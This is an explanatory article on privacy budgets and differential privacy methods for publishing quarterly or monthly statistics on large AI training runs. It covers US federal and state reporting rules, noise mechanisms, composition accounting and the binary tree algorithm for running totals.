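# Privacy budgets for quarterly and monthly statistics on AI training compute

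## Recurring compute reports and the basics of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group while revealing little about any one member. The publisher adds a measured amount of random noise to each figure before release and tracks how much all the releases together could reveal. Its best-known use is in the 2020 US Census, but it can also protect companies. Several governments now ask developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on their work, and an office that receives these reports might want to tell the public how many companies are training very large models and whether that number is rising. A company would be harder to hide in such a figure than a resident is in statistics about a city, because the figure would cover at most a few dozen companies and the office would publish a new one every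 month or quarter.

### Measuring a training run

A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data. The developer's computers repeatedly make a prediction, measure the error and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights), often for weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

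There are two common ways to estimate training compute. The first, a rule of thumb for most language models, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens thus takes about 10^26 operations. The second way multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Both estimates depend on how operations are counted. Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third, and an office that counts this as one operation would report half the total of an office that counts it as two.

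Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it, a few suppliers provide most of it, and nobody can train a large model without it. Lu adds that in the United States, a duty to report objective quantities, such as processing power used or the length of a run, would probably survive a constitutional challenge, whereas demands for subjective assessments or for access to customers' data might not.

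### The 2024 proposal

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a rule that would have created a regular compute report (Federal Register, 2024). Any US company, organization or individual would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or building a large computing cluster, or if it planned to do either in the next six months. A cluster counted as large if its machines were joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical top speed was above 10^20 operations per second. A multiplication with its addition counted as two operations.

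Running at its theoretical top speed, a cluster exactly at the cluster threshold would need 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the training-run threshold of 10^26 operations. Real runs are much slower, and at 40% of top speed the same job takes about 29 days. One such cluster could therefore complete three reportable runs in a quarter.

Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The Bureau would then have sent each company questions about its training activities, its security measures, who held the finished weights, and the results of safety tests, with 30 days to answer. The Bureau would have returned incomplete filings for revision within 14 days, so a statistic compiled on the due date would have been provisional. A company that had once reported and then had nothing more to declare would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

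The Bureau wanted to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. This would help the government judge whether the defense industry would have the models it needed and whether those models were safe and secure. The number of companies is a simple count, and the Federal Register notice estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. The notice also stated that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

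The rule never took effect. Its mandate came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. AGORA, a public database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed but not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), though that entry relies on a copy collected in November 2024, before the revocation. It is less clear whether the Commerce Department ever formally withdrew the rule. The Bureau had collected similar information only once, through a mandatory survey it sent out in January 2024.

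### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

State legislatures have since acted to fill the gap, but with a different aim. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They cover risk, and the law does not require developers to report compute totals.

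The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold as California's law and requires the same quarterly summaries, which go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with an act that also takes effect at the start of 2027, though many of its duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). As in California and New York, the reports that large developers send to state officials are risk assessments and incident reports (DLA Piper, 2026). According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three laws have transparency, safety frameworks and incident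 reporting in common.

California and New York use compute only to decide whom their laws cover, and they count it differently from BIS. They add the compute used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to that of the original run. A developer who used 8 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 3 × 10^25 on further training of the same model would be over the state threshold, but on a plain reading of the federal proposal, neither run would have been reportable. Anyone who wants to publish a count of "large runs" first has to decide whether to add later training to the original run.

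Starting in 2027, California's office must produce a yearly public report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about safety incidents, and New York's must do the same starting in 2028. Neither law's list of definitions includes "anonymized" or "aggregated". Both laws forbid the office to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, but officials must work out for themselves how much a total over a few companies reveals about each one.

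Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were before it in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, also used the 10^26 threshold and counted later modifications toward it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It would have required transparency and incident reports from every developer past the threshold, and an annual audit and registration from larger ones, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The SAFE AI Act is probably the most likely route back to recurring compute reports, because it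 would let the government limit the inputs to frontier development, and a regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without regular figures on compute.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also sets a compute threshold for stricter duties, at 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold, and the Act provides for a public list of these models. These duties apply to each model separately and do not produce a periodic total.

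No government publishes an official recurring series on large training runs, so any account of what one would reveal is about a design that nobody has built yet.

### From the filing to the published figure

A filing and a statistic need different kinds of protection. The filing names the company and goes to officials, who need to see it unaltered, so secrecy law and access controls protect it. Under the 2024 proposal, the Defense Production Act would have barred the government from publishing what companies submitted unless the President found that withholding it was contrary to the national defense. Differential privacy plays no part in protecting filings. An office can collect every filing the law allows without using any of its privacy budget, because the budget covers only what the office publishes.

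An invented example makes the second kind of protection concrete. Suppose that a government office receives filings from 40 companies, well above the Bureau's old estimate, and that the list of the 40 is public and stays the same. The office publishes statistics for five years, which makes 20 reports if they are quarterly and 60 if they are monthly. Each report contains two figures:

- The active-company count is the number of companies that trained above the threshold during the period. Each company contributes 0 or 1.
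- The running total of runs is the number of training runs above the threshold begun since the series opened. Each run counts once, in the period in which it began.

A company that starts a training run in February and finishes it in May would be active in two quarterly reports or four monthly ones. Its run would enter the cumulative total once, in the first-quarter or February report, and remain in the total in later reports.

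Suppose 12 of the 40 companies trained in the first quarter and the office publishes the exact count. A chip supplier knows from its order book what 39 of the companies did, and 11 of those trained. The supplier subtracts and learns that the fortieth company trained too, even though no filing leaked and the office published only a count, without names. Hardly anyone knows all but one of the answers in a census, but a supplier could plausibly know that much about 40 companies that share suppliers, investors and former employees.

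### The definition

Differential privacy limits what the supplier can learn, however much it knows already. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the basic definition in 2006. Let M be the procedure that turns the filings into a published figure, including whatever random noise the office adds. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ in one protected unit, for instance in whether one company trained during the quarter. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

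Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This means that whatever the office publishes would have been almost as likely if that one unit's data had been different. The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped. The office chooses the unit, which could be one training run, one company's data for one quarter, or one company's data over the whole series. The same noise gives a much weaker guarantee for the last than for the others.

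The number ε (epsilon) bounds the privacy loss. With δ at zero and ε = 0.5, no result can be more than e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely under one version of the data as under the other. So if the supplier initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the fortieth company trained, one report can move that estimate only within the range of 38% to 62%. A smaller ε narrows that range but requires more noise.

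The number δ (delta) is the probability with which the bound may fail. It has to be very small because the definition does not limit how much information is revealed when the bound fails. For example, an office that published its entire file with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition. A δ of one in a hundred would therefore be reckless, and a value such as one in a million is more usual.

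Differential privacy does not stop a company from announcing its own training run. It also does not hide facts about the group that would be visible whatever any single company did, such as a doubling of the number of active companies.

### Noise

The amount of noise depends first on sensitivity, the most that one protected unit can change a published figure. For the active-company count in a single report, the sensitivity is 1 because each company adds either 0 or 1 to the count.

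The standard method for such a count draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of a noise value x is

(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = sensitivity / ε.

With sensitivity 1 and ε = 0.5, the scale b is 2. Let y be the figure before any rounding. The density of y is proportional to e^(−|y−12|/2) if the true count is 12, and to e^(−|y−11|/2) if it is 11. The distances from y to 12 and from y to 11 never differ by more than 1, so the ratio of the two densities never exceeds e^0.5, which is the protection promised by ε = 0.5.

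Suppose the first quarter's true count is 12. The office draws a random noise value, say −1.7, adds it to get 10.3, and publishes 10. Rounding does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because no processing of the noisy figure can do so without going back to the filings. The supplier knows that the true count is either 11 or 12. A published 10 is 1.65 times as likely if the true count is 11 as if it is 12, so the supplier's estimate of the probability that the fortieth company trained falls from 50% to 38%, even though the company did train.

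Ordinary readers pay for this protection too. The noise stays within 1.4 of zero half the time and within 6 of zero 95% of the time, and the rounded figure equals the true count in only about 22% of draws. A reader who sees 10, and whom the office has told how the noise works (which it can do safely), can conclude that the true count probably lies between 4 and 16. The same calculation for other values of ε shows the exchange on offer:

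| ε | Laplace scale b | 95% of noise values lie within | Highest estimate an outsider can reach from an even bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | ±30 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | ±6 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | ±3 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | ±1.5 | 88% |

The noise does not grow with the size of the count. An error of 6 would be negligible in a count of a city's residents, but here it is half the true figure. At ε = 0.1, a count that can only range from 0 to 40 would carry almost no information. Such large noise relative to the counts is the main difficulty in applying differential privacy to such a small industry. Another difficulty in the United States is a 2026 Commerce Department order that banned added noise.

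The other common choice is Gaussian noise, from the familiar bell curve. It needs a δ above zero. A standard formula, valid for ε below 1 and somewhat more cautious than it has to be, sets the standard deviation at

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For the same count, with ε = 0.5 and δ at one in a million, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation σ of 10.6. The Laplace noise above has a standard deviation of only 2.8, so Gaussian noise is the worse choice for a single count. It has an advantage when one unit can change many figures, because the two methods measure sensitivity differently. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the changes, while Gaussian noise depends on the square root of the sum of their squares. If a company can change each of 20 quarterly counts by 1, the first measure is 20 and the second is about 4.5.

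### The privacy budget

Random noise stops protecting a figure if the office publishes it too many times with fresh noise. If the office published the first quarter's count a hundred times this way, the average of the hundred figures would have a standard deviation of 0.28, and anyone could work out that the true count was 12. An office that plans to publish repeatedly therefore sets a privacy budget, the total ε it allows for all releases from a body of data. Each release uses part of the budget, and the rules of composition determine how the privacy losses add up. Once the budget is used up, the office has to stop publishing figures from those data or admit to a weaker guarantee than it promised.

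Publishing a running total of training runs is similar to publishing the same count repeatedly, because each run adds 1 to the total in the first report that includes it and in every later report. Over five years, a run that began in the first quarter affects all 20 figures in a quarterly series, and one that began in the first month affects all 60 in a monthly series. The count of active companies is not cumulative, but a company that trains in every quarter still affects all 20 quarterly reports.

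## How privacy loss adds up from one report to the next

The office adds separate noise to each of the 20 quarterly counts of active companies, but an outsider can read all 20 together. How much they reveal about a company depends on the unit of privacy, which is what the office has promised to protect.

### The unit of privacy

The privacy loss for whichever unit the office chooses depends on how many reports would change if that unit's data were different. Suppose the office adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 to every count of active companies. One company's data for the first quarter affects only the first-quarter report, so the loss is 0.5 no matter how many reports follow. The loss is larger for a training run that spans several periods, and largest for a company that appears in every quarter.

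| Unit of privacy | Quarterly reports affected | Total ε | Monthly reports affected | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's data for one quarter | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| One run, February to May | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| One company over five years | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

The noise is the same in every row, and some totals are smaller because the privacy guarantee covers less. An office that protects individual training runs also has to assume a maximum run length, because a nine-month run can appear in four quarterly reports or ten monthly ones.

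Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, distinguished event-level privacy, which hides a single event, from user-level privacy, which hides everything one participant ever does. They gave the example of a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms. Most people would visit once, so hiding one visit would hide the visitor. People use a search engine repeatedly, so hiding one search does little to protect them. The 40 companies in the invented series are like the search users because they contribute data repeatedly. A competitor would also learn more from knowing that a company has trained continuously for two years, or has stopped, than from knowing about one quarter, and only a guarantee for the whole series covers such patterns.

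*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies streams in which adding or removing one event moves every later event by one place, so the usual proofs don't apply. A statistical office avoids this problem by reporting on calendar dates, because a company without a training run contributes a zero for that quarter and all other entries stay where they were.

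The running total of runs raises a different difficulty, since one company can begin several runs in a quarter. If the guarantee covers one run with ε = 0.5 and a company begins three, the loss for the three together can reach 1.5. This rule is known as group privacy: a guarantee of ε for one unit implies kε for a group of k units. When δ is above zero, the group's failure probability grows much faster than its ε. The formula that Chan and colleagues give for it is

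δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

If ε is 0.5 and δ is one in a million for a single run, δ rises to about five in a million for three runs, which is tolerable, and to 3.4% for 20 runs. An office that protects single runs this way therefore cannot rely on group privacy to protect a company that trains often.

### Basic composition

The totals in the table come from basic composition, the simplest rule for adding up privacy loss:

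ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives a short proof that privacy losses add up across reports. The office draws fresh noise for each report, so the probability of a sequence of reports is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one company's data can make one report at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. It can make two reports at most 1.65 × 1.65, or about 2.72, times as likely, and 20 reports at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. If the guarantees for individual reports include a δ, the δ values also add up.

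Steinke illustrates the need for such a rule with an employer who pays for health insurance and receives regular counts of how many employees are getting prenatal care. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count rises in the week when one employee took a day off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that the employee is pregnant. An exact count of active companies has the same weakness in any quarter when only one company is known to have opened a new data center. Adding separate noise to each count obscures the change from one count to the next, and composition measures how much of that protection remains after many counts.

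The rule also applies to publishers that don't coordinate. If offices in California and New York each published a noisy count of the same companies with ε = 0.5, the combined privacy loss would be at most 1.

### The averaging attack

Suppose the true count stays at 12 for five years. An outsider who averages the 20 quarterly figures cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 2.83 to 2.83/√20, or 0.63. Averaging the 60 monthly figures cuts it to 0.37. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the average matches the true count about 57% of the time for the quarterly series and 83% for the monthly one, compared with 22% for a single report.

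The attack also works when the total changes from quarter to quarter. The chip supplier who knows what the other 39 companies did each quarter can subtract the number that trained from that quarter's noisy count. This leaves 20 noisy readings of the fortieth company, each centered on 1 if it trained and on 0 if it did not. If that company did the same thing every quarter, averaging these readings works just as well as it does with a constant total.

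The basic composition bound already covers this attack, because it holds for anything an outsider might do with the 20 figures. But the attack shows why the office cannot say the whole series has ε = 0.5 just because each report does.

### When one quarter resembles the next

Protecting only one company's data for one quarter, which an office might do to avoid a total of 10, is a weaker promise than it looks if companies tend to behave similarly from one quarter to the next. A company that trained in spring and autumn probably trained in summer too, so the spring and autumn reports also reveal something about summer.

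In *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations*, Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2017) calculated how correlations over time affect privacy loss. They assume an attacker who knows everyone else's data and how likely the target is to move from one state to another between reports. The privacy loss for one period has a backward part, from that period's report and all earlier ones, and a forward part, from that report and all later ones. The total is the sum of the two parts minus the report's own ε, which both parts include.

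If the target's data never changes, each new report is another release of the same data, so after ten reports with ε = 0.1 each, the privacy loss for any single period can reach 1. If the attacker knows of no connection between periods, the loss stays at 0.1. Between these extremes, the loss rises with each report but can level off.

In the running example, suppose that each company has a 90% chance of doing in one quarter what it did in the quarter before, and a 10% chance of switching. With ε = 0.5 per report, the backward loss B follows the recursion

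B_t = 0.5 + ln[(0.9 e^(B_(t−1)) + 0.1) / (0.1 e^(B_(t−1)) + 0.9)].

The backward loss starts at 0.5 in the first quarter, rises to 0.90 in the second and 1.20 in the third, and levels off near 1.81. The forward loss follows the same pattern, counting back from the last quarter. For the tenth of 20 quarters, the total is about 3.1. An outsider who initially sees a 50% chance that the company trained that quarter could become 96% certain, although the office's stated ε of 0.5 suggests a limit of 62%. Part of the total loss comes from reports published after the tenth.

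Cao and colleagues also prove that such correlations do not increase the loss for the whole series. A company's total privacy loss over 20 quarters is at most 20 × 0.5 = 10, whether or not the attacker can predict one quarter from another. The choice of unit therefore depends partly on which attackers to plan for. A guarantee for one quarter holds in full only against outsiders who cannot connect that quarter with the others, and people who follow the AI industry usually can. A guarantee for a window of several consecutive reports covers more than one quarter but less than the whole series, and budgets that renew are based on it.

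### Advanced composition and concentrated differential privacy

Basic composition assumes that every report reveals as much as it possibly can. This almost never happens, because the noise sometimes points toward the truth and sometimes away from it. The privacy loss of a published result is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two versions of the data. With ε = 0.5, it always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Steinke shows that its average is at most ε²/2, or 0.125, and its variance at most ε². Over k reports, the average total therefore grows in proportion to k, but by at most 0.125 per report instead of the 0.5 counted under basic composition. The typical deviation from that average grows only with √k. If the office accepts a small δ, it can ignore the rare cases in which nearly all the noise points the same way.

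Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan turned this idea into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. In the form that Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give for k reports with the same ε and no δ of their own, it reads

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

A tighter version divides the first term by e^ε + 1. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues use it as their benchmark in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022).

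Zero-concentrated differential privacy offers a tidier way to do nearly the same accounting. It replaces ε with a number ρ (rho), which limits the average size of the privacy loss and how far it strays from that average. As Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, define it, a procedure M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for any two versions D and D′ of the data that differ in one unit,

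D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every α > 1.

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The larger α is, the more weight it gives to rare results that are far likelier under one version than under the other. An office can use the definition with four rules:

- A guarantee of ε with no δ implies ρ = ε²/2.
- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = sensitivity²/(2σ²).
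- The ρ values of successive reports add up.
- A total of ρ implies ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), for any δ the office chooses.

Each quarterly report has ρ = 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so the total for 20 reports is 2.5. With δ at one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, and the last rule gives ε = 2.5 + 2√(2.5 × 13.8), or about 14.3. For 60 monthly reports, ρ is 7.5 and ε is about 27.9. The next table compares all the rules for one company over five years, with δ at zero in the first row and one in a million in the rest.

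| Accounting rule | 20 quarterly reports | 60 monthly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 30 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 form | 18.2 | 39.8 |
| Advanced composition, tighter form | 14.2 | 27.7 |
| Zero-concentrated | 14.3 | 27.9 |
| Exact calculation for Laplace noise | 9.7 | about 21 |

All of these are valid upper limits on the same loss, so the office may quote the smallest. For the quarterly series, both forms of advanced composition and the concentrated route give larger limits than plain addition. This is because their formulas add a margin of √(2 ln(1/δ)), or 5.3, standard deviations to the average loss to cover all but one case in a million. In the quarterly series that margin alone is 11.8, more than the 10 that could be lost if every report revealed the maximum.

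Setting kε equal to the concentrated formula shows when the square root starts to pay:

k = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − ε/2)².

At ε = 0.5 per report, the break-even point is just over 49 reports, which takes more than 12 years to reach with quarterly publication or a little over four with monthly publication. A smaller ε lowers the break-even point, but never below 28 reports at this δ. The square-root formula helps far more when an agency publishes many figures with a small privacy loss each. For 1,000 figures with ε = 0.05 each, addition gives a total ε of 50, while concentrated differential privacy gives about 9.6.

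The exact calculation in the last row uses the full distribution of the privacy loss. Losses from independent reports add, so a computer can derive the distribution of the total from that of a single report. For 20 reports, the result is barely below 10. The worst outcome, in which every noise value points the same way, has a probability of 2^−20, just under one in a million. A δ of one in a million barely covers it and leaves almost no room for outcomes that are nearly as bad. For 60 reports, the probability of the worst outcome is negligible, and the exact figure is well below those from both simple formulas.

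The gap between 27.9 and 21 comes from summarizing Laplace noise with a single number, ρ. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats ρ as a one-number summary of a whole curve, nearly tight for Gaussian noise, and raises the question of how much information it loses for other kinds. An office that plans many reports could switch to Gaussian noise. With the same standard deviation of 2.83, ρ is 0.0625 per report, half the value for Laplace noise, and the total ε is 9.6 for 20 quarterly reports and 18.1 for 60 monthly ones. Gaussian noise is therefore slightly better for the quarterly series and much better for the monthly one, although it is the worse choice for a single count.

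Under concentrated accounting, privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of reports a company changes, but with the square of the change to any one figure. If a company changes 20 separate reports by 1 each, the total loss is 20ρ. If it changes one figure by 20, as a company with 20 runs might, Bun and Steinke show that the loss is 20²ρ, or 400ρ. A running total has both problems, because a company's runs accumulate in it and are counted again in every later report. Tree and matrix algorithms reduce the loss from the repeated counting.

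### What ε does not measure

A total ε of 10 is high compared with the values Dwork and colleagues had in mind, which were between 0.01 and about 1.1, though they called the choice of ε "a social question". The total limits what the reports could reveal in the worst case, so it does not measure what an attacker has learned from the published reports.

Suppose the fortieth company trained in all 20 quarters, and the supplier initially considers "always" and "never" equally likely. The bound of e^10 would allow the supplier to reach 99.995% certainty, but only if all 20 published figures, before rounding, were at or above the true count. The average loss per report is much smaller. For Laplace noise on a count, it is e^(−ε) − 1 + ε, which is 0.107 at ε = 0.5, or 2.1 over 20 reports. That total gives odds of about 8 to 1, making the supplier 89% sure. In roughly 15% of cases, the supplier wrongly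 concludes from the 20 reports that the company more likely never trained.

An 89% certainty may still be more than the company would accept, so a high ε matters even when the average loss is below the worst case. Over 60 monthly reports, the average loss is 6.4, which corresponds to odds of about 600 to 1. The supplier then typically knows the answer, although the average loss is still far below the formal limit of 30.

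A published ε also depends on how exact the accounting is. The US Census Bureau calculated the privacy loss of its 2020 Census with concentrated differential privacy. Su, Su and Wang (2024), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private*, redid the calculation for the same noise with a more exact method. They found that between 8.5% and 13.8% of the budget had gone unused at each of the eight geographic levels, from the nation down to the block. At the state level, ε fell from 11.07 to 10.13 with no change to the published data. The Bureau could have had the same official guarantee with 15% to 25% less noise variance at each level.

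### Filters and odometers

So far the office has fixed ε for every report in advance, but in practice it might want to change ε later. If the published count jumps from 10 to 19, officials might want a more precise figure next quarter, with ε = 1 instead of 0.5. If the count barely changes, the office might rather save its privacy budget. The usual composition theorems let an analyst choose each new question based on earlier answers, but as Rogers and colleagues pointed out, they require the number of questions and the ε of each to be fixed beforehand.

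An office that wants more freedom can use a privacy filter or a privacy odometer. Before each report, a filter checks the ε values used so far together with the next one, and it stops publication if the total would exceed a preset budget. An odometer has no preset budget and instead gives an upper limit on the privacy loss so far after each report. With probability 1 − δ, all of these limits hold at once.

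The simplest way to track total privacy loss is to add up the ε values of the reports. Rogers and colleagues prove that this sum remains valid even when the office picks each ε after seeing earlier results. Suppose the budget for one company is 10 over the whole series. If four of the first eight quarterly reports use ε = 1 and the other four use 0.5, the office has used 6. The remaining 4 covers eight more reports at 0.5, so the series ends after 16 quarters instead of the 20 possible with every report at 0.5.

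Advanced composition does not carry over so easily. Inserting the ε values that the office happened to use into the ordinary formula can understate the loss. The filter in the 2016 paper repaired this, but with constants too large for practical use. Whitehouse and colleagues removed that penalty. Their filter allows a new report only if, with that report included,

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ ε_budget,

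where Σε² is the sum of the squared ε values. When all the ε values are equal, this is the concentrated formula again, so freedom to adapt costs nothing extra. It also has the same weakness in a short series. With a budget of 10, δ at one in a million and ε = 0.5 per report, this filter stops the series after 10 reports, while simple addition allows 20.

Odometers are harder to build than filters because their limits on privacy loss have to hold whenever the office checks them. Rogers and colleagues prove that in some cases no odometer can match the best filter. Whitehouse and colleagues give odometers that are either as tight as advanced composition at one moment chosen in advance or nearly as tight at all moments.

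All of this assumes that the office bases its choices on the published, noisy results. If an official orders an extra report because the filings show that one company has tripled its training compute, the decision itself reveals something about the company, and no ε in the ledger accounts for that loss.

Exact accounting brought the monthly figure down from 30 to about 21, but it is not safe in general as a filter. Two groups independently proved in 2026 that an office can exceed its budget even if it recomputes the true total after each report and stops when the total reaches the budget. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, constructed a case with one first report and two possible continuations. Either continuation would stay within the budget if the office chose it beforehand, but choosing after seeing the first result can exceed the budget, because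 an adversary can pick whichever continuation reveals more given that result.

Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that an exact filter is safe for every budget only if any two combinations of permitted reports can be ranked, with one at least as private as the other in every respect. Reports with Gaussian noise meet this condition because more noise is always more private. Reports required only to satisfy some ε do not meet it once several are combined. Even then, the true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of reports and with 1/ε and 1/δ.

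An office that uses Laplace noise can therefore rely on the exact figure of 21 for its monthly series only if it fixes every ε before the first report. To adjust ε later, it has to fall back on a simpler filter or switch to Gaussian noise.

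## Algorithms for statistics updated over time

The composition rules add up the privacy losses from all the reports, taking the noise in each one as given. An office that publishes a running total can also change how it computes the total, since each report repeats nearly all the data in the one before. If it adds noise to the data once and reuses the noisy result in later reports, the same training run no longer uses up privacy budget 20 times.

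### Continual observation

Dwork and colleagues posed this problem in 2010, and Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song posed it independently at about the same time. In their model, called continual observation, one entry arrives at each step, and the algorithm publishes an estimate of the running total before the next entry arrives. The privacy guarantee covers the whole sequence of estimates. In the simplest version, each entry is 0 or 1. The number of runs begun in a quarter can be larger, but a single run still changes only one entry by 1, so the same algorithms work with the same noise.

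Dwork and colleagues judged accuracy over the whole series as well, and wanted an error bound that holds for every estimate at once with high probability. They also wanted the algorithm's internal memory to reveal nothing if someone seized or subpoenaed it. That protection would be of little use to an office that has to keep the filings anyway.

### The binary tree on eight quarters

Both groups arrived at what researchers now call the binary tree algorithm. *Count on Your Elders*, by Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, describes a version close to Chan, Shi and Song's, and it is the easier one to follow by hand.

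Suppose the office plans eight quarterly reports on the running total of runs and wants to protect each run with a total ε of 2. It groups the quarters into blocks of four sizes:

- eight blocks of one quarter each
- four blocks of two quarters: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8
- two blocks of four quarters: 1–4 and 5–8
- one block of all eight

When a block's last quarter ends, the office counts the runs begun in that block and adds Laplace noise to the count. It draws this noise only once. A run begun in the first quarter belongs to four blocks (1, 1–2, 1–4 and 1–8), and no run belongs to more than four. With ε = 0.5 for each block, basic composition gives a total ε of 2. Each block's noise has scale 2 and a standard deviation of 2.83, the same as in a single active-company count at ε = 0.5.

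To publish a total, the office adds the noisy counts of the fewest blocks that exactly cover the quarters so far. Writing the quarter's number as a sum of powers of two gives the blocks. Seven is 4 + 2 + 1, so the seventh total uses blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Here is one invented series with one set of noise draws:

| Quarter | Runs begun | True total | Blocks used | Noise | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
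| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 20 | 1–2 | −2.9 | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 1–2, 3 | −2.9 + 0.6 | 26 |
| 4 | 12 | 40 | 1–4 | 3.4 | 43 |
| 5 | 13 | 53 | 1–4, 5 | 3.4 − 1.1 | 55 |
| 6 | 10 | 63 | 1–4, 5–6 | 3.4 − 0.8 | 66 |
| 7 | 14 | 77 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 3.4 − 0.8 + 4.7 | 84 |
| 8 | 15 | 92 | 1–8 | −1.7 | 90 |

No total needs more than three blocks, so the standard deviation is at most 2.83 × √3, or 4.9. Seven of the 15 blocks, such as 2 and 5–8, never appear in a running total, so the office can leave them out.

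The error grows slowly because doubling the number of reports adds only one more size of block. With n reports there are about log₂ n sizes. Each run then belongs to at most log₂ n blocks, which sets the noise in each block, and each total adds up at most log₂ n blocks. The variance of a total is therefore at most about

2 (log₂ n)³ / ε².

Growth as a power of a logarithm is called polylogarithmic. The office has to know n in advance, because n determines the number of block sizes, which determines the noise. Counting with no known end date takes an extra step.

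Andersson and Pagh (2023) point out in *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* that the error is uneven. In the example, the eighth total uses one noise value and the seventh uses three, so a reader would need a different margin of error for each quarter. They fix this by building a somewhat larger tree and storing data only at positions whose binary numbers have equally many zeros and ones, so that every total includes the same number of noise values.

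### The tree against simple addition

Two other ways to publish a running total are more obvious. The first is for the office to recompute the exact total each quarter and add fresh noise, but each of the 20 totals would then get only a twentieth of the budget. The second is to add noise to each quarter's count of new runs and sum the noisy counts. Each run appears in exactly one quarterly count, so every count can use the full ε of 2. The noise in each count has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the noise in the sum of 20 counts has a standard deviation of 0.71 × √20, or about 3.2.

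This table gives the standard deviation of the total with Laplace noise when the guarantee covers one run and the total ε is 2. The values are for the last report with simple addition and for the report with the largest standard deviation with the tree.

| Method | 20 quarterly reports | 60 monthly reports | 1,826 daily reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total with fresh noise | 14.1 | 42.4 | 1,291 |
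| Adding up noisy counts | 3.2 | 5.5 | 30.2 |
| Binary tree | 7.1 | 9.5 | 24.6 |

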